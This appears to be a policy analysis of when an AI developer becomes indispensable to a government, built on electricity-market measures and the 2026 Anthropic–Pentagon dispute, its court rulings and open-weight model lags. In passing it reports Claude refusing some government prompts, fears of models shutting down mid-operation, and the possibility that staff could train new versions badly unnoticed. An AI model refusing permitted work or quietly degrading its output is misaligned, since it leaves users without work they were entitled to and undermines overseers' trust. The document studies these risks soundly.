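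A single test result shows who could do a task on one date. Germany's cartel office looks instead at how often an electricity producer is indispensable over a year, and presumes dominance at 5% of the time. An auditor could adapt this rule by choosing a fixed performance level and counting the days on which only one developer's models reached it:

Share of days alone = days with exactly one developer at or above the level / all days in the period

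The auditor should count a developer's older models as well as its newest, and stop counting as soon as any other developer reaches the level. Five per cent of a year is just over 18 days.

On the first AISI simulation, Anthropic was alone for up to 34 days, from April until AISI's result for GPT-5.5. That is about 9% of a year, so even a short lead can exceed the German limit. But many users of AI can wait 34 days for a replacement, unlike electricity customers. An auditor could therefore count only the days of a lead beyond what the agency could wait. If the agency could wait 30 days, no more than four of the 34 would count.

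The leader in general ability changes quickly too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) ranked Google first on 28 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026) recorded a score of 65, which put Anthropic first. OpenAI's new model took second place on 17 November, and another Google model took third a day later.

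The share of days that a company spends alone at or above a fixed level depends heavily on the level chosen. If the level is Gemini 4 Carbon's score, Google was alone at or above it for 12 days at most, or about 3% of a year. If it is Fable 5.2's score of 65, Anthropic would exceed the 5% limit unless a rival reached 65 within 18 days. If it is somewhat lower, all three companies would reach it, so none would be alone.

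The example also shows that a public ranking is weak evidence about government work. When Gemini 4 Carbon came first, only selected users could try it, so most agencies could not have used it. A ranking also doesn't show whether the second or tenth model is good enough for a given task. The order also depends on who compiles it. Five days before Google took the lead, a different index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

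A general index can hide the ability an agency needs. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 was better than Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but much worse at writing exploits, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference. Index makers also replace old tests as models master them. Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October 2026, so an auditor could not simply compare scores from before and after the change. Holding models to a fixed performance level therefore requires a test that doesn't change.

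### How open-weight models limit a lead

Open-weight models put a rough upper limit on how long a developer can be the only one at a given level of capability. If open-weight models are 93 days behind and a company reaches a new level today, one of them should match it in about 93 days, even if no closed rival does. A government can then keep its own copy of that model, so the company's lead at that level ends permanently.

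Researchers have measured the lag in different ways. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only cyber ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

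| Estimate in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September, citing Epoch AI | General | Average over several models | About 4 months |
| Barry, autumn | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
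| Raschka, 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The general estimates of the gap get shorter during the year, but they come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that the gap is closing. For cyber work, AISI found a smaller gap in July than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, and Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's range. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

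Even the shortest lag in the table would leave a developer alone in the lead for about three months. Another closed developer usually catches up sooner, as happened on AISI's first simulation and in the November rankings. Open-weight models matter most when all the closed developers refuse the work or stop improving at a task.

The limit doesn't apply when the threshold keeps rising. If an agency always needs the best available cyber model, an open-weight model that matches last spring's leader isn't good enough, and one developer could stay indispensable by keeping its model ahead of the others. The agency may also have tasks with a fixed threshold, such as checking old software for known kinds of flaws, and the open-weight model remains useful for those.

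A US agency that refuses to use Chinese models would wait 177 days, going by Raschka's estimate for Amazon's Ergo, instead of the 93 days estimated for Kimi. If authorisation and installation then took as long as ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil, the agency would wait another 203 days, for a total of 380. It could avoid much of the second wait by installing an open-weight model in advance and replacing it as better versions appear.

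## Does being indispensable give a supplier leverage over a government?

The pivotal-supplier test and the residual supply index (RSI) measure only whether a supplier can leave a government without something it needs. An indispensable supplier can do that, but it may still be unable to change what the government does. That leverage also depends on whether the government can compel the supplier, punish it or bear the loss until a replacement is ready.

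In late February 2026, Anthropic's RSI for the US military's classified work was 0, yet the Pentagon rejected the company's two conditions and ended the relationship. Anthropic didn't give way either, although it faced penalties that it later said could cost it billions of dollars.

### Supply that a government can compel

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, if the company refused the Pentagon's terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The 1950 law lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. Hegseth said the Pentagon could use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions.

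Supply that a government can compel is not withheld, so an auditor should add it back to the index:

RSI = (S − Sⱼ + Xⱼ) / D

S is total eligible supply, Sⱼ is supplier j's part of it, and D is demand. Xⱼ is the amount of j's supply that the government could obtain within the time horizon without j's consent. Electricity regulators treat power under long-term contract much the same way.

In the invented example, A was the only supplier ready for the routine task, so its RSI was 0. If the agency could force A to keep supplying the 100 units it needs, A's RSI would be 1. If a lawsuit delayed the order by three weeks, both X and the RSI would be 0 for those weeks.

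The Pentagon could have compelled some kinds of supply from Anthropic more easily than others. It already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could not shut down. The ban on the two uses was only a contract term that the company could not enforce technically, so an order could have formally lifted it. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, and an order would not change how an installed copy behaves. New versions would be the hardest to compel, because Anthropic's staff would have to train them, and officials might not notice if the staff did the work badly.

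Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so the courts never decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to drop its conditions. An auditor should therefore calculate the RSI twice, once with X at zero and once with X at the amount government lawyers believe they could enforce. X would usually be lower for a foreign government dealing with an American developer, because that government could keep using a copy it had installed but could not invoke the act.

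### Punishing a refusal

The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252, a procurement law, lets the defense secretary exclude a company from contracts for national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Duffy noted in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the government had never publicly used section 3252 against a company. Its only public use of the 2018 act had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

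Hegseth's announcement went further than either law. It barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

Excluding a supplier doesn't change that supplier's own RSI, since the calculation removes it anyway. But it reduces total supply, which makes the remaining suppliers harder to replace. If the agency in the invented example excluded A while all five suppliers were eligible, fewer developers would have to refuse together to cause a shortage:

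| Demand | Smallest refusing coalition with A available | Smallest refusing coalition with A excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C and E | B, C and E |
| 150 | A, B and C | B and C |
| 400 | A and any two of B, C and E | Any two of B, C and E |

The punishment may also make the remaining developers less willing to refuse. In its later appeal, Anthropic argued that letting the exclusion stand would put US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A government could therefore have fewer alternatives and still face a lower risk of refusal. The RSI would show only the loss of alternatives, because it doesn't measure developers' willingness to refuse.

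### What the courts decided

The California court set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It was left arguing that it could no longer trust the company. The court found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first.

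The court also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Losing an essential supplier would do more harm, so a buyer can reasonably worry about depending on one, but that dependence is not evidence that the supplier intends sabotage.

Anthropic could win this case without regaining any military work, because the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

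The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached a different result under the 2018 act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

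Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". This is a good argument about the Pentagon's dependence over several years, since an old model falls behind, but it is much weaker for a single military operation, because Anthropic could not alter the copy already in use.

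*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority also pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had described an episode of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that a refusal can happen by accident, but it is weak evidence about the military's version, Claude Gov.

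The law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. An auditor would have to examine many of those uses, since relying on a supplier may be dangerous for one task and harmless for another.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The California court relied on the Pentagon's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 act is broader.

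Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's words described different threats.

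The majority's reasoning could cover almost any developer. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded that this was true of other AI models too. The reasoning may apply even more strongly to OpenAI, which can update the safeguards on its classified models.

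On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

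### Restricting a supplier because it is pivotal

Electricity sellers can also lose freedom over their prices by becoming indispensable. When the grid operator PJM caps the offers of a seller that fails its three-pivotal-supplier test, customers keep their electricity but the seller can no longer profit from their dependence.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which is a much riskier response to a pivotal supplier than PJM's. Excluding the company immediately would have caused the very shortage the Pentagon feared, which helps explain why Hegseth demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the military for up to six months. PJM also applies a published test to every seller and doesn't buy the electricity for its own use. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and designated the company after failing to get the contract it wanted.

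*Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, defends the Pentagon's underlying concern. A military may see a supplier that can suspend service in a crisis as an operational weakness, even if the supplier has good ethical reasons. Because terms such as "human in the loop" are imprecise, company executives could end up deciding what they mean during an operation. If each developer set its own rules, an operation might also comply with one contract and break another.

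The majority in the D.C. Circuit expressed a similar fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of the negotiations gives this fear some support. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions.

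Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, argued that the punishment damaged American credibility. A developer can enforce limits in a government contract only by walking away, so the limits mean little if the government punishes companies for leaving. Duffy also warned that the designation made American AI a greater regulatory risk for defence contractors than Chinese open-weight models, since no Chinese AI company had received the same label.

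Several leading American developers signed agreements with the Pentagon within about two months of the punishment, so it did not drive them away. But they may have signed because they feared the same treatment, and their agreements don't show that they trusted the government. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors.

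A guaranteed notice period would partly address both concerns. The developer could still leave, but would have to keep supplying existing work for an agreed time. The military finished replacing Claude about 220 days after the break, so a 180-day guarantee would have covered all but about 40 of them. Like an offer cap, a notice period would limit what a pivotal supplier could gain from the buyer's dependence without cutting off supply.

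### Reporting the cost of switching

A supplier can have an RSI well above 1 and still be hard to replace. The index counts a replacement as soon as it can meet demand, but a government may have to rebuild software, retrain staff and accept worse results for a while. Before the break, a senior defence official told Axios, in a remark Duffy quoted, that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". The official added that the Pentagon would punish Anthropic for forcing its hand. In this case, the Pentagon resented the difficulty of switching and did not treat it as a reason to concede.

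These costs fell unevenly across civilian agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. Three days later, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members also had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

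An auditor should report switching cost beside the RSI instead of combining them. Suppose an agency with 1,000 staff uses one supplier for a chat assistant and another for a model inside its case-handling software. Each supplier has an RSI of 3, but replacing them would take very different amounts of work:

| Cost in staff hours | Chat assistant | Model in case-handling software |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and testing software | 500 | 20,000 |
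| Retraining staff | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Slower work during the change | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 90,000 |

These figures are invented, but an agency could estimate its own by rehearsing a replacement. It should list any lasting loss of quality separately. If the new chat assistant made more mistakes and each employee spent an extra 15 minutes a week correcting them, the agency would lose 13,000 hours a year, twice the time lost in the switch itself.

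### How long a reading lasts

A government can make a supplier less important by adding others, so the position an RSI measures may not last long. New power stations take years to build, but the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Anthropic could have disrupted much more of the military's classified work by withdrawing its consent in February than in October.

A supplier can use up its leverage by refusing to supply. While the government still depends on the supplier, it has a reason to negotiate to avoid a withdrawal. If the government pays to install alternatives after a refusal, a second refusal would do less harm. Even if a threat to withdraw fails, the government may respond by preparing a replacement.

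A developer might try to extend the benefit of a short lead by securing favourable terms in a long contract. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied from the start of its two-year military agreement. The Pentagon may have accepted them because it wanted Claude, or because it did not yet object to such limits. Either way, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation in March 2026, according to the Clearinghouse, so the two-year term gave the company little protection.

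An auditor should date every test result and repeat the test when a new model is authorised for a network, a contract ends or the government excludes a supplier. Court rulings can also change the result. If the full D.C. Circuit overturned the exclusion, Anthropic could become eligible for military work again, although the Pentagon would not have to buy from it.

### A limit on use instead of a higher price

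Newbery's formula predicts the mark-up on electricity prices from a supplier's residual supply index (RSI), but it cannot predict whether a government will accept a limit on its use of AI. A power company withholds some of its output to sell the rest at a higher price. Anthropic refused two uses and offered to keep supplying the others, at nominal cost during the transition. It wasn't trying to raise the price, so the elasticity of demand cannot show how the Pentagon would react.

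An offer cap does not carry over directly either, because no one can calculate a fair price for a use that a developer considers wrong.

It is more useful to compare what the government would lose in each case. It has a reason to concede if:

(L × T) + W > V

L is the daily harm from unmet demand, T is the number of days until a replacement is ready, and W is the switching cost. V is the government's loss from conceding, including the effect on other suppliers' demands.

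Suppose losing a supplier would cost an agency $2 million a day for 30 days, plus $10 million to switch. The supplier wants a limit that would cost the agency $20 million:

| Situation | Cost of losing the supplier | Cost of conceding | Reason to concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier would ask for the same limit | $70 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Four other suppliers would ask for limits that cost as much | $70 million | $100 million | No |
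| An installed copy would keep working for 28 of the 30 days | $14 million | $20 million | No |
| A replacement is ready at once | $10 million | $20 million | No |

The supplier is equally indispensable in the first two cases but has leverage only in the first. In the last case it is not pivotal, but it could still win a limit that would cost the agency less than $10 million.

The Pentagon's position was closest to a mixture of the second and third cases. According to Amodei, the two restrictions had not held back the military's work, so accepting them might have done little harm at first. But Fried argued that the Pentagon objected mainly to the precedent of letting a company set such limits. Losing Anthropic also harmed the Pentagon less than one would expect from an RSI of 0, because the installed copy kept working and the company had offered to help with the transition. By limiting that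 harm, Anthropic gave up much of the leverage it might have had.

Although none of OpenAI's models was yet running on the classified networks, the company obtained some limits on the military's use of them. The Pentagon needed new suppliers, so OpenAI could bargain over its terms for joining.
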